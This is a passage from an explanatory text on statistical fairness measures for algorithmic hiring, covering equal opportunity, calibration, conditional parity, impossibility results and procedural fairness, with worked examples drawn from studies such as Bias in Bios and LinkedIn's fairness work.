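If the system selected 90 of the 300 unqualified men instead of 30, equal opportunity would still hold, because both true positive rates would still be 80 per cent. Equalised odds would fail, because an unqualified man would be three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman. Whether this harms women depends on how scarce the places are. A bank can lend to every good applicant, but an employer with a fixed number of interviews would give 60 more of those interviews to unqualified men. This is a reason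 to prefer equalised odds at the competitive stages of hiring.

Unlike equal selection rates, both conditions allow a perfect predictor. Hardt and his co-authors also argue that they improve incentives. If a system uses one cut-off for everyone and judges a small group poorly, qualified members of that group lose out. Under equal opportunity, the employer must instead accept weaker decisions until it finds better information about the group.

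Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would make under each rule, assuming it profits only from people with at least an 82 per cent chance of avoiding default. With a single cut-off for all races, the lender earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but among applicants who would have repaid, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The lender earned 92.8 per cent under equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent under equalised odds and 69.8 per cent under equal selection rates. Equalised odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict. An employer's figures would differ, since a bad hire and a bad loan have different costs.

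The lender met the equal opportunity condition by setting a separate cut-off for each race. To meet equalised odds, it also had to decide partly at random for applicants with scores in a middle range. Either way, two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions because of their race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, object to this in bail decisions. They prove that the rule that best balances public safety against the burden of detention applies one risk threshold to all defendants, and point out that this holds everyone to the same standard. In hiring, equal true positive rates might require an interview cut-off of 60 for women and 65 for men. A man who scores 63 has a fair complaint if the scores mean the same thing for both sexes, but a much weaker one if the system underrates women.

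### Ways to report the gap

The survey by Fabris and colleagues contains four measures that follow directly from equal opportunity. (A fifth outcome measure conditional on y, the mean error difference, applies to numerical scores and is closely related to the accuracy measures.) The simplest is the true positive rate difference:

TPRD = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = g) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s ≠ g).

The false negative rate ratio (FNRR) divides the share of qualified people in group g whom the system rejects by the corresponding share for everyone else. In the pool, TPRD is 0 and FNRR is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. If the system selected only 72 of the 120 qualified women, their true positive rate would be 60 per cent. TPRD for women would then be −20 percentage points and FNRR would be 2, so a qualified woman would be twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

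FNRR compares rejections, so its strengths are the reverse of DI's. It is most useful for an early filter that removes few people and can mislead at a competitive final stage. An employer that selects 10 per cent of qualified men and 2 per cent of qualified women has an FNRR of only 1.09, even though qualified men are five times as likely to be selected.

With more than two groups, an auditor can calculate TPRD for each group against everyone else and combine the results in a root mean square (RMS):

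RMS = √[(1/G) × Σ TPRD_g²],

where G is the number of groups. Take three ethnic groups with equal numbers of qualified candidates and true positive rates of 80, 80 and 50 per cent. The differences are 15, 15 and −30 points, and the RMS is about 21 points. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. It also discards their direction. Rates of 50, 50 and 80 per cent produce the same 21 points, although in that case one group is ahead of the others instead of behind them.

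These three measures describe a system at one threshold. Extended equality of opportunity (xEO) covers all of them. It compares the scores of qualified candidates in two groups and reports the largest gap at any threshold t:

xEO = max over t of |Pr(r ≤ t | y = 1, s = g) − Pr(r ≤ t | y = 1, s ≠ g)|.

Statisticians call this the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Suppose 80 per cent of qualified men and the same share of qualified women score above 50, but 45 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women score above 70. An audit at a threshold of 50 would find no gap, but xEO is at least 0.25. A recruiter who raised the threshold to 70 after the audit would select qualified men and women at those unequal rates.

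Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues at LinkedIn introduced the idea behind xEO in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020). Internet companies often choose a threshold by experiment after building a model, or pass the scores on to other systems, so nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter. The paper's method replaces each person's score with its percentile among the qualified members of the same group, so any threshold selects the same share of qualified people from each group.

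Nandy and colleagues tested the adjustment on live recommendations of people to connect with, where y recorded whether a user sent the recommended person an invitation. The groups were frequent and infrequent users of the site. Invitations to infrequent users rose by 5.7 per cent and accepted invitations by 4.9 per cent, with no significant change for frequent users. Neither group is defined by a sensitive attribute, so the test is more informative about whether the method works at scale than about its effect on women or ethnic minorities.

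They also had to correct y, because users respond more to people near the top of a list. An invitation therefore partly reflects where the old ranking placed someone. The correction gives more weight to responses at lower positions. A CV search engine that learns from recruiters' contacts has the same problem, because recruiters cannot contact qualified candidates on pages they never open.

### Gender gaps in 28 occupations

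The best-known measurement of TPR gaps in this field comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each began with a sentence that named the person's occupation, one of 28. The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to infer the occupation from the rest, as a recruiting tool might when it searches the web for surgeons or software engineers. Here y is the stated occupation, and a true positive is, for example, a surgeon whom the classifier labels as one.

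They represented the text in three ways: a record of which words appear, averaged word vectors, and a neural network that reads the words in order. With the simplest, the classifier recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of female surgeons, a TPRD of −16.5 points for women. The same pattern appeared in most occupations. The classifier recognised women better relative to men in occupations with a larger share of women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three representations.

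Gaps of this kind make existing imbalances worse. If π is a group's share of the people in an occupation, its share of the true positives is

π × TPR_g / TPR,

where TPR is the rate for everyone in the occupation. Whenever the smaller group has the lower rate, its share shrinks. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier recognised. De-Arteaga and colleagues then simulated a series of such steps, in which the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the imbalance grew over ten rounds.

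The formula also shows that equal opportunity stops a system from widening an imbalance but does not narrow it. With equal true positive rates, women would be 14.6 per cent of the recognised surgeons, the same share as before. In the example pool, women are 29 per cent of the candidates recorded as qualified and 29 per cent of the qualified candidates selected. Someone who thinks past discrimination produced the 14.6 per cent may therefore consider equal opportunity too weak.

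Removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps but did not close them, and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. The correlations with the share of women remained above 0.7. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, a separate model could still guess a person's gender from the cleaned text 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, partly from words such as "husband" and "women". The remaining differences may come from how men and women describe themselves, or from different specialisms within an occupation.

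Recognising a surgeon's biography is much simpler than judging whether to hire the surgeon, and these classifiers are old. But the data remain in use for testing language models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1 to name people's occupations. It was right for 76 per cent of women and 69 per cent of men, and the overall TPR gap was 6 points. The root mean square of the gaps, taken across occupations rather than across groups as in the hiring survey, was 28.5 points. One method of reducing bias raised accuracy from 72 to 77 per cent and cut the overall gap slightly, but increased the root mean square to 30.4. The root mean square should matter more to an employer that recruits for particular occupations, because the overall gap can look small when a classifier overlooks female surgeons but also overlooks male nurses.

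Results on the biographies are hard to compare because researchers summarise the gaps differently. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), on bias in language models trained on synthetic data, averages the squared gaps without taking the square root. On that scale, the 16.5-point gap for surgeons is only 0.027.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) drops the condition on y and measures how far the occupations that a model predicts for women differ from those it predicts for men. One small model that named the right occupation for 29 per cent of people had a gap of 13 per cent, while another that was right for 47 per cent had a gap of 28 per cent, so the less accurate model looks fairer. The men and women in the data have different occupations, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap, although its true positive rates would all be 100 per cent.

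### Profiling and relevant features

A gap in true positive rates does not show what caused it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* demonstrates this with two imagined lenders, both of which use the most accurate score available. The first lender's score includes the language that applicants speak at home, which is related to repayment only because it indicates their ethnic group. The second lender's score uses only wealth, which in this example directly determines the chance of repayment and differs between the groups. Most people would call the first practice profiling and find the second easier to defend.

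Both scores violate equalised odds, and with suitable numbers they match in every statistic an auditor can calculate from scores, groups and outcomes, so any test that uses only those three must produce the same result for both lenders. An auditor who also saw the features would still need assumptions about what they mean and what causes what to judge the lenders. Hardt and his co-authors therefore offer their conditions for finding problems to investigate, and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

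We can tell the lenders apart only by deciding that wealth is a legitimate basis for a loan and home language is not. Measures that condition on x build such judgements into the comparison.

### Differences that features explain

Suppose an employer fills two jobs from 1,000 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 200 of 400 selected (50%) | 50 of 100 selected (50%) |
| Job 2 | 20 of 200 selected (10%) | 30 of 300 selected (10%) |
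| Both jobs | 220 of 600 selected (37%) | 80 of 400 selected (20%) |

DI is 0.20 / 0.367 = 0.55 over both jobs, far below the four-fifths threshold, but 1 within each job. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the job that is harder to get. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this kind of measure to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

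Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) call the part of a gap that such a variable accounts for explainable, and the rest illegal discrimination. "Illegal" is their technical label, not a legal finding. In the table, the whole gap of 16.7 percentage points is explainable. If the employer selected only 40 women for job 1, the gap would grow to 19.2 points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if men and women had the same selection rate for each job, midway between their actual rates. These rates would be 45 per cent for job 1 and 10 per cent for job 2. Given the jobs they applied for, 33.3 per cent of men and 18.8 per cent of women would then succeed. The explainable part is therefore 14.6 points, which leaves 4.6 points of illegal discrimination.

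Corbett-Davies and colleagues state the corresponding requirement under the name conditional statistical parity, which is the same thing as conditional demographic parity (CDP). If ℓ stands for the legitimate features, then for every group g and every value of ℓ,

Pr(ŷ = 1 | ℓ, s = g) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | ℓ).

Their example is that black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should be detained at the same rate. They also describe the repair that Kamiran and his co-authors proposed, which keeps the total number of favourable decisions in each subgroup and redistributes them until the rates match. If the employer had selected 200 men and 40 women for job 1, it would instead select 192 men and 48 women, keeping the total at 240, and leave its decisions for job 2 unchanged.

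The remainder in the earlier calculation can be close to zero even when the employer treats the sexes unequally in both jobs. Suppose the employer selects 40 per cent of the women for job 1 and 20 per cent for job 2, while the men's rates stay at 50 and 10 per cent. Women are then 10 points behind in job 1 and 10 points ahead in job 2, but the unexplained remainder is less than 1 point. Xu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute gaps, which gives 10 points. The signed figure measures whether women lose out overall, while the absolute figure measures whether the employer treats comparable people alike, which matters because women who applied for job 1 do not benefit from the higher rate in job 2.

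Small subgroups soon become a problem here too. Two jobs, four levels of education and three bands of experience produce 24 subgroups, with an average of 17 women in each. The usual workaround is regression, such as log-rank regression. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls the measurement of CDP violations underexplored.

### Which variables may excuse a difference

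Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the decision-maker or an inspector can choose any variables as fair. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls this freedom a risk, because a decision-maker can use it to game the measure, and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose instead. The risk is serious, since the choice alone can raise a DI from 0.55 to 1.

Whether to condition on the job depends on facts that are not in the two-job table. If the applicants chose freely between the jobs, the employer can reasonably say that the overall gap reflects their choices. But if people applied to the company and a recruiter decided which job to consider them for, the same figures would mean that the recruiter steered three-quarters of the women and only a third of the men towards the job with a 10 per cent success rate. Conditioning on the job would then excuse the decision that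 caused the harm. In intermediate cases, women may have chosen job 2 because the advertisement for job 1 seldom reached them, or because its wording put them off.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) uses the term included-variable bias for the distortion caused by controlling for factors that are irrelevant to the decision's purpose. For example, an employer might select 60 per cent of applicants who played a team sport at university and 20 per cent of the others. Half of the 600 male applicants played one, as did a quarter of the 400 female applicants. The employer therefore selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, a DI of 0.75, but men and women with the same sporting history are selected at equal rates. If sport has nothing to do with the work, the conditional result of no gap is wrong, because women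 have lost jobs to an irrelevant preference.

Leaving out a relevant variable causes the opposite problem, omitted-variable bias. An auditor who did not know there were two jobs would take a DI of 0.55 as strong evidence of unequal treatment. An omission can also conceal discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women hold the required licence. The employer selects 30 men and 30 women, all with licences. An auditor who ignored the licence would see equal selection rates of 30 per cent, even though the employer selected 75 per cent of the licensed men and only 50 per cent of the licensed women.

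Controlling for every available variable or for very few therefore makes an audit worse, in different ways. Jung and colleagues propose a three-step procedure called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses the available information to estimate how well a favourable decision about each person would serve the decision-maker's stated goal. The analyst then compares groups, controlling only for that estimate, and finally tests how far an unmeasured factor could change the result. They tried the procedure on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found that traditional tests of discrimination can mislead.

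For an employer, the estimate would be each applicant's chance of doing the job well. If university sport did not predict performance, it would receive no weight and could not excuse a gap, while the driving licence would count in full. Relevance then depends on evidence, which leaves the employer much less discretion. But the method requires a goal the analyst can measure, which in hiring means a trustworthy y. If supervisors underrate women, features more common among men will appear to predict good performance, and the procedure will accept them as relevant. Conditioning on x in this way therefore still depends on the performance records that an auditor might have hoped to avoid using.

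A feature can also predict performance and still be a doubtful justification for unequal selection rates. Fabris and colleagues list several features that look like individual choices or achievements but vary by group. Women have more gaps in employment because they do more caregiving. They also tend to search for work closer to home, possibly for the same reason. Recruiters favour prestigious universities and certain extracurricular activities, which correlate with family wealth. An employer may have a sound business reason to care about recent experience, and a critic can accept that reason and still think the resulting gap is unfair to mothers. Showing that recent experience predicts performance doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is about who should bear the consequences of caregiving.

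The same feature may also mean different things in different groups. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) gives a lending example in which accepting women and men with the same credit history at the same rate would disadvantage the women. It concludes that the measure is appropriate only where equal treatment is justified within the subgroups that the legitimate features define. In hiring, two years as a team leader may reflect more ability in someone from a group that managers were slow to promote. Selecting people with the same title at the same rate would then select too few from that group.

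### What people in hiring mean by "qualified"

In Kaya and Bogers' interviews at the Danish agency Jobindex, most of the agency's staff began their definitions of fairness with qualifications. One recruiter said that, regardless of origin, age or gender, "you can be contacted with a job, if you have the qualifications". Several job seekers agreed that employers should look only at the match with the job.

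Kaya and Bogers read these first answers as individual fairness, since they were about treating similar people alike. When the interviewers asked how one could check a list of 20 recommended candidates, people compared groups instead, and many wanted to compare the list with the pool of available candidates. One recruiter said that a list with 18 women from an evenly split pool would be a problem. A job seeker thought equal numbers of men and women would be wrong for nursing, where most of the qualified people are women. Only one of the 40 participants fully supported equal quotas.

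Another suggestion was that if 5 of the 25 qualified candidates in the database were women, one in five of those contacted should be a woman. Ten contacts would then include eight of the 20 men and two of the 5 women, a selection rate of 40 per cent for each group. Kaya and Bogers mapped this idea to CDP, conditioned on being qualified, and it emerged as one of their key measures. A related statistic, conditional demographic disparity, features in debates on EU discrimination law.

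The interviewees' rule would be identical to equal opportunity if y = 1 meant "qualified" in their sense. In practice, though, their sense of "qualified" is a judgement about features. When a Jobindex recruiter draws up a shortlist, nobody knows how the candidates would perform, so "qualified" has to mean that the CV appears to meet the requirements in the job posting.

The interviewees did not agree on which features count. One of the agency's sales staff wanted to include personality, and another wanted cultural fit, as did one of the companies. Kaya and Bogers cite philosophers who consider this a mistake. Including cultural fit would certainly weaken the measure. An employer could turn away everyone who differed from the current team, record them as poor fits and still satisfy CDP, because they would no longer count as qualified.

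Kaya and Bogers themselves warn that conditioning on qualifications may contribute to unfairness. Where men have long dominated a field, women's skills, education and work experience may differ from men's for historical reasons, and a measure that conditions on these qualifications will count the resulting gap in selection rates as fair. Some interviewees were slow to see such a problem. When shown an imaginary search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top, a few said that the men must be better qualified or that the ranking simply followed the search criteria.

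The study's sample was narrow, since all the interviewees had dealings with one agency in Denmark, seven of the nine job seekers were men, and only five companies took part. The researchers, not the interviewees, translated the answers into formal measures, and they did not calculate those measures on the agency's recommendations. The interviews are good evidence that people in hiring think of fairness as equal treatment of the qualified, but weaker evidence for any particular version of CDP, because the interviewees left open what makes someone qualified and who should decide.

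## Equal accuracy for all groups

Employers use hiring tools to predict who will do a job well, so a natural standard of fairness is that the predictions should be equally accurate for every group. On this view, a tool that predicts men's performance reliably and women's poorly is unfair to women, even if it selects both at the same rate. Selecting more men can be fair if the predictions are equally accurate for both.

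### Scores with one meaning

The best argument for this view comes from employment testing. Suppose 80 per cent of the women who score 70 on a test succeed in the job, but only 60 per cent of the men with that score do. An employer that ignores the difference will pass over women who are more likely to succeed than the men it hires. If it knows about the difference, it has a reason to consider an applicant's sex when interpreting the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument for risk scores in general in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score means different things for two groups, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

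Calibration, also called sufficiency, removes that incentive because people with the same score are then equally likely to be recorded as qualified, whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that testing specialists describe a calibrated test as free from predictive bias. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the true probability of being qualified, so that 70 per cent of people who score 0.7 are qualified.

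Predictive parity is the corresponding condition for decisions. It requires every group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected candidates who are recorded as qualified:

Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = g) = Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = h).

An auditor can check this measure using only the selected candidates' records. This helps when selection means getting the job, because employers see job performance only for the people they hire.

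A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once an employer applies a cut-off. Suppose every selected candidate scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and each score is the true probability of being qualified for both sexes. If two-thirds of the selected men score 0.9 and two-thirds of the selected women score 0.6, then 80 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women will be qualified. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. If the scores are imperfectly calibrated, the remaining gap in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error.

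### The debate of the 1960s and 1970s

American psychologists argued over these ideas after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 drew public attention to the tests that employers and universities used. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving people with equal chances of succeeding in a job unequal chances of getting it. In the same year T. Anne Cleary proposed a statistical test under which an exam was biased for a group if a single prediction line, fitted to everyone, consistently overestimated or underestimated that group's later results.

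Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the exam was therefore biased in their favour, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may have been more biased than the exam.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test, and proposed selecting from each group in proportion to its number of successful members. In the example pool, 300 men and 120 women are recorded as qualified. The system selects 270 men and 124 women, giving ratios of 0.90 and 1.03. By Thorndike's standard it favours women, although it selects a smaller share of them. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, which computer scientists much later named equal opportunity.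 Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year without endorsing it.

Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Several participants concluded that the definitions reflected different values and that no one could choose between them using statistics. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole and a co-author wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

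The question was still unanswered in 1981, when the United States Employment Service began to rank test-takers only against others of their own ethnic group, without any prior public debate. This "race-norming" became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

### LinkedIn's case for calibration

LinkedIn has since adopted a standard close to Cleary's. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains the company's policy for systems that distribute scarce opportunities, such as its search tool for recruiters. By default, people with the same score should have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. The company calls this predictive parity, but its formula conditions on the score, which makes it calibration in Chouldechova's terms. The paper also describes the aim as similar scores for "equally qualified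 candidates", which sounds like equal opportunity. That would mean comparing the scores of equally qualified people, whereas the formula compares the outcomes of people with the same score.

Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and women make up 20 per cent of the people qualified for the job. To raise the women's share, an engineer would have to treat candidates differently by gender and decide how far to compensate for past barriers. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues support the policy partly because they think engineers lack the context for that decision. They want the model to predict accurately and the product team to pursue equity separately, for example by alerting recruiters when women are under-represented in a search.

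The approach was tested on a feature that recommends other members' profiles. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. Methods that kept gender out of the model left at least 10.7 points of the initial 13.3-point gap. A correction that adjusted scores by gender closed the gap in offline tests. In a live experiment, it narrowed the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2 per cent. The company therefore had to process women's and men's scores differently to make a given score mean the same for both. The outcome was a connection between members, not a successful hire, so the test shows that calibration is achievable but is weak evidence about its effects on hiring.

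The company concedes that its standard can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the site, the data contain few successes for them, and a calibrated model will give low scores even to those who are highly qualified. The company proposes setting aside some sessions, perhaps 5 per cent, for featuring promising people about whom the model has little data, and using their results in later training.

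### Comparing the size of errors

The three accuracy measures in the survey by Fabris and colleagues test neither calibration nor predictive parity. They compare how closely a system's output matches the records in each group. The absolute-error difference, which the survey labels MAE (mean absolute error), is for systems that predict a numerical rating:

MAE = mean of |y − r| in group g − mean of |y − r| outside group g.

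The balanced classification rate difference (BCRD) is for yes-or-no decisions. A group's balanced classification rate is the average of its true positive rate and its true negative rate, the share of unqualified candidates whom the system rejects:

BCRD = (TPR_g + TNR_g)/2 − (TPR_h + TNR_h)/2,

where h stands for everyone outside g. Averaging the two rates stops a system from looking accurate merely because most candidates are unqualified. In the example pool, rejecting every woman would be correct 70 per cent of the time, but the balanced rate would be only 50 per cent. The actual system has a balanced rate of 85 per cent for both sexes, so BCRD is zero.

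The mutual information difference (MID) compares how much the decision reveals about the record in each group. Mutual information is the sum, over all combinations of ŷ and y, of

Pr(ŷ, y) × log₂[Pr(ŷ, y) / (Pr(ŷ) × Pr(y))].

Mutual information is zero when the decision is unrelated to the record. In the pool it is 0.40 bits for men and 0.35 for women, although their error rates are identical. Most of this gap comes from the base rates, because a decision can remove more uncertainty when half of a group is qualified than when 30 per cent is. Even a perfect system would score 1 bit for men and 0.88 for women, so a non-zero MID does not prove unequal accuracy.

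All three measures compare predictions with records, so they need y for every candidate and inherit its biases. If assessors rate women 5 points below their ability and a model reproduces those ratings exactly, its measured error for women is zero.

Mean error difference (MED) uses the same ingredients as the absolute-error difference but keeps the sign of each error:

MED = max over g of mean(y − r) − min over g of mean(y − r).

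If a model scores every man 5 points too high and every woman 5 points too low, the difference in absolute error is zero but MED is 10. With a cut-off of 70, a man whose true rating is 66 would pass with 71, and a woman whose true rating is 74 would fail with 69. The survey classifies MED as an outcome measure because it shows which group benefits from the errors.

MED can also be zero when absolute errors differ between groups. If a model misjudges women by 10 points and men by 2, and is too high as often as too low, the signed errors average out to zero in both groups. Strong women will still lose places to weaker women more often than strong men lose places to weaker men. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) therefore checks both measures for a system that scores video interviews. Where accuracy differs between groups, the paper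 suggests lowering the cut-off for the less accurately scored group, or for everyone, and letting later interviews filter out weak candidates. Like other group-specific cut-offs, the first option has the drawback that people with equal scores receive different decisions.

### Why the standards conflict

Equal error rates and equal predictive value both sound like equal accuracy, but they usually cannot hold together. In a group with base rate b, the share of candidates who are both qualified and selected is b × TPR. The share who are unqualified and selected is (1 − b) × FPR. It follows that

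PPV = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR].

Chouldechova gives the same relationship in a rearranged form, with TPR written as one minus the false negative rate:

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For men in the example pool, this gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. For women, it gives 0.43 × 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.10. Because the base rates differ, these error rates can be equal only if the predictive values differ, as they do here (89 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women).

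An employer who wanted equal predictive values would have to let an error rate differ between the groups. It could keep selecting 80 per cent of qualified women but admit 12 unqualified women instead of 28. That would raise the women's PPV to 89 per cent and lower their selection rate from 31 to 27 per cent. If the employer kept the false positive rate at 10 per cent for both groups, selecting every qualified woman would raise the women's PPV only to 81 per cent. To lower the men's PPV to the women's present 77 per cent, it would have to select just 103 of the 300 qualified men. Chouldechova describes both kinds of adjustment and thinks it better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

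Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They combine strict calibration with two balance conditions, under which qualified people in each group have the same average score and so do unqualified people. Call these averages P and N. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

b = b × P + (1 − b) × N.

Two groups with different values of b can satisfy this with the same P and N only if prediction is perfect (P = 1 and N = 0). For example, if a strictly calibrated score averages 0.8 for qualified people of both sexes in the pool, it must average 0.20 for unqualified men and 0.09 for unqualified women.

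The only exceptions to this theorem are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The conditions can be approximately met only when one of these cases nearly holds. Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception, a system that never selects an unqualified candidate. Such a system has a PPV of 100 per cent in every group and can miss the same share of qualified people in each. Loosening the definition of calibration may not help, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form.

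*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a calibrated score and the pool's base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Whenever both groups had the same cut-off, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. Lowering the other group's cut-off to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, equal to that of the first group.

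### What the results leave open

Despite both results, an employer can still combine predictive parity with equal opportunity, which concerns only the true positive rate. The adjustment that admits 12 unqualified women achieves both. The selection rates then have the same ratio as the base rates, 0.27 to 0.45, which gives a DI of 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

The theorems do not show which standard matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. The theorems also give no reason to prefer human judgement to software, because a recruiter who estimates candidates' chances by intuition faces the same constraints.

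They also take the base rates as given. Chouldechova warns that her data on criminal defendants include only the offenders the police caught, so differences in policing could distort the comparison. In hiring, biased ratings could create or exaggerate the difference in base rates that causes the conflict.

Base rates may also change in response to the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to meet a standard partly because of how a classifier will treat them. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. But if the standard is consistently harder for one group to meet, achieving both requires different stakes for the two groups. An employer might have to offer women a larger reward for qualifying, which many people would consider unfair.

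### Who gains from the errors

Fabris and colleagues criticise accuracy measures for not accounting for which outcome candidates prefer. Suppose a system selects 90 per cent of qualified men and 70 per cent of qualified women, and rejects 70 per cent of unqualified men and 90 per cent of unqualified women. The balanced rate is 80 per cent for both groups, so BCRD is zero, but the system rejects qualified women three times as often as qualified men and selects unqualified men three times as often as unqualified women.

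One response is to compare the kinds of error directly. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) defines "treatment equality" as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. In the example pool, the system wrongly rejects 60 men and wrongly selects 30, a ratio of 2. It wrongly rejects 24 women and wrongly selects 28, a ratio of 0.86. By this standard the errors are harsher on men, even though qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of rejection. The ratio depends on how many people in each group are qualified, so it is a poor measure of how the system treats individuals.

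Defenders of accuracy can reply that it also benefits candidates, because a strong applicant has little chance to stand out if the tool cannot distinguish strong from weak members of her group. They can add that calibration does reveal the direction of errors. For example, LinkedIn's check showed that its model underrated women, and the correction raised their scores.

However, calibration does not guarantee that a score is informative. Suppose a strictly calibrated tool gives every man in the pool a score of 0.5 and every woman 0.3. MED is zero. With a cut-off of 0.4, the tool selects every man and no women, but BCRD and MID are also zero because its decisions are equally uninformative for both sexes. Only the absolute-error difference shows a gap, and it makes the tool look more accurate for women.

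No employer would knowingly buy such a tool, but a real one could partly resemble it. If a developer left out information that distinguishes strong women from weak ones, the women's scores would cluster around the women's average. The scores could remain calibrated while fewer women cleared a high cut-off. Comparing the groups' true positive rates would show that qualified women were losing out, and restoring the missing information would improve both the employer's predictions and those women's chances.

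## Fair process, wording and downstream effects

Selection rates and error rates describe what a system decides or predicts about the candidates who reach it. Process, representational and impact measures address complaints that these rates do not cover. A woman may object to the information an employer used, whatever the result. The wording of an advertisement may have put her off applying, or a job site may have recommended worse-paid vacancies to her than to similar men.

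### Procedures that people accept

Procedural justice concerns how an organisation reaches a decision rather than who benefits. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, use Leventhal's 1980 list of six components. A fair procedure is consistent, accurate and ethical, suppresses bias, represents the people it affects and allows them to correct mistakes. For example, if software misreads a CV and misses two years of experience, the candidate should be able to get the error fixed, even if someone else would have got the job anyway.

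Computer scientists have mostly looked at a smaller part of the procedure, the choice of features. In 2016, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed asking people which features they approve of. In 2018, they suggested eight properties that might explain the answers, including whether the feature is relevant and whether it causes the outcome. For example, someone who thinks a home address has no bearing on the work will probably call its use unfair, while someone who believes that long commutes make people resign may accept it.

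This approach gives the people affected a say, but they may approve of a rule because they misunderstand what it achieves. Morse and colleagues asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine looking for a job at a company that used a hiring algorithm. Each read about one of four algorithms: one with no fairness rule, one that ignored demographic characteristics, one with equal selection rates, or one with equal true positive rates. Only the algorithm that ignored demographics seemed procedurally fairer than the one with no rule, and it also made people keener to apply.

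In earlier theoretical work, the researchers had ranked that rule last of the three for its capacity to signal a fair procedure. They also point out that it often fails in practice because of proxies. The participants responded to short descriptions of imaginary employers, so the experiment shows what sounds fair to people who have not seen how much a CV reveals about an applicant's group membership.

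### Measuring what the data reveal

Research on hiring mostly measures how well the features predict the sensitive attribute, usually with sensitive AUC (sAUC). The auditor trains a separate classifier to guess, say, gender from the features x, then tests it on candidates it has not seen. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. A value of 1 means that the classifier always ranks them correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

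Ground-truth regression (GTR) examines the recorded qualification instead. The auditor fits the model

ln[Pr(y = 1) / Pr(y = 0)] = β_x x + β_s s + μ,

where μ is a constant, and reports β_s, the weight on the sensitive attribute. In the example pool, the odds of being recorded as qualified are 1 for men and 0.43 for women. With no features in the regression, GTR for women is therefore ln(0.43) = −0.85. If it moved to zero once the auditor added education and experience, those features would account for the whole gap. A remaining gap would suggest that the people who made the records treated similar men and women differently, or that the auditor had left out something relevant.

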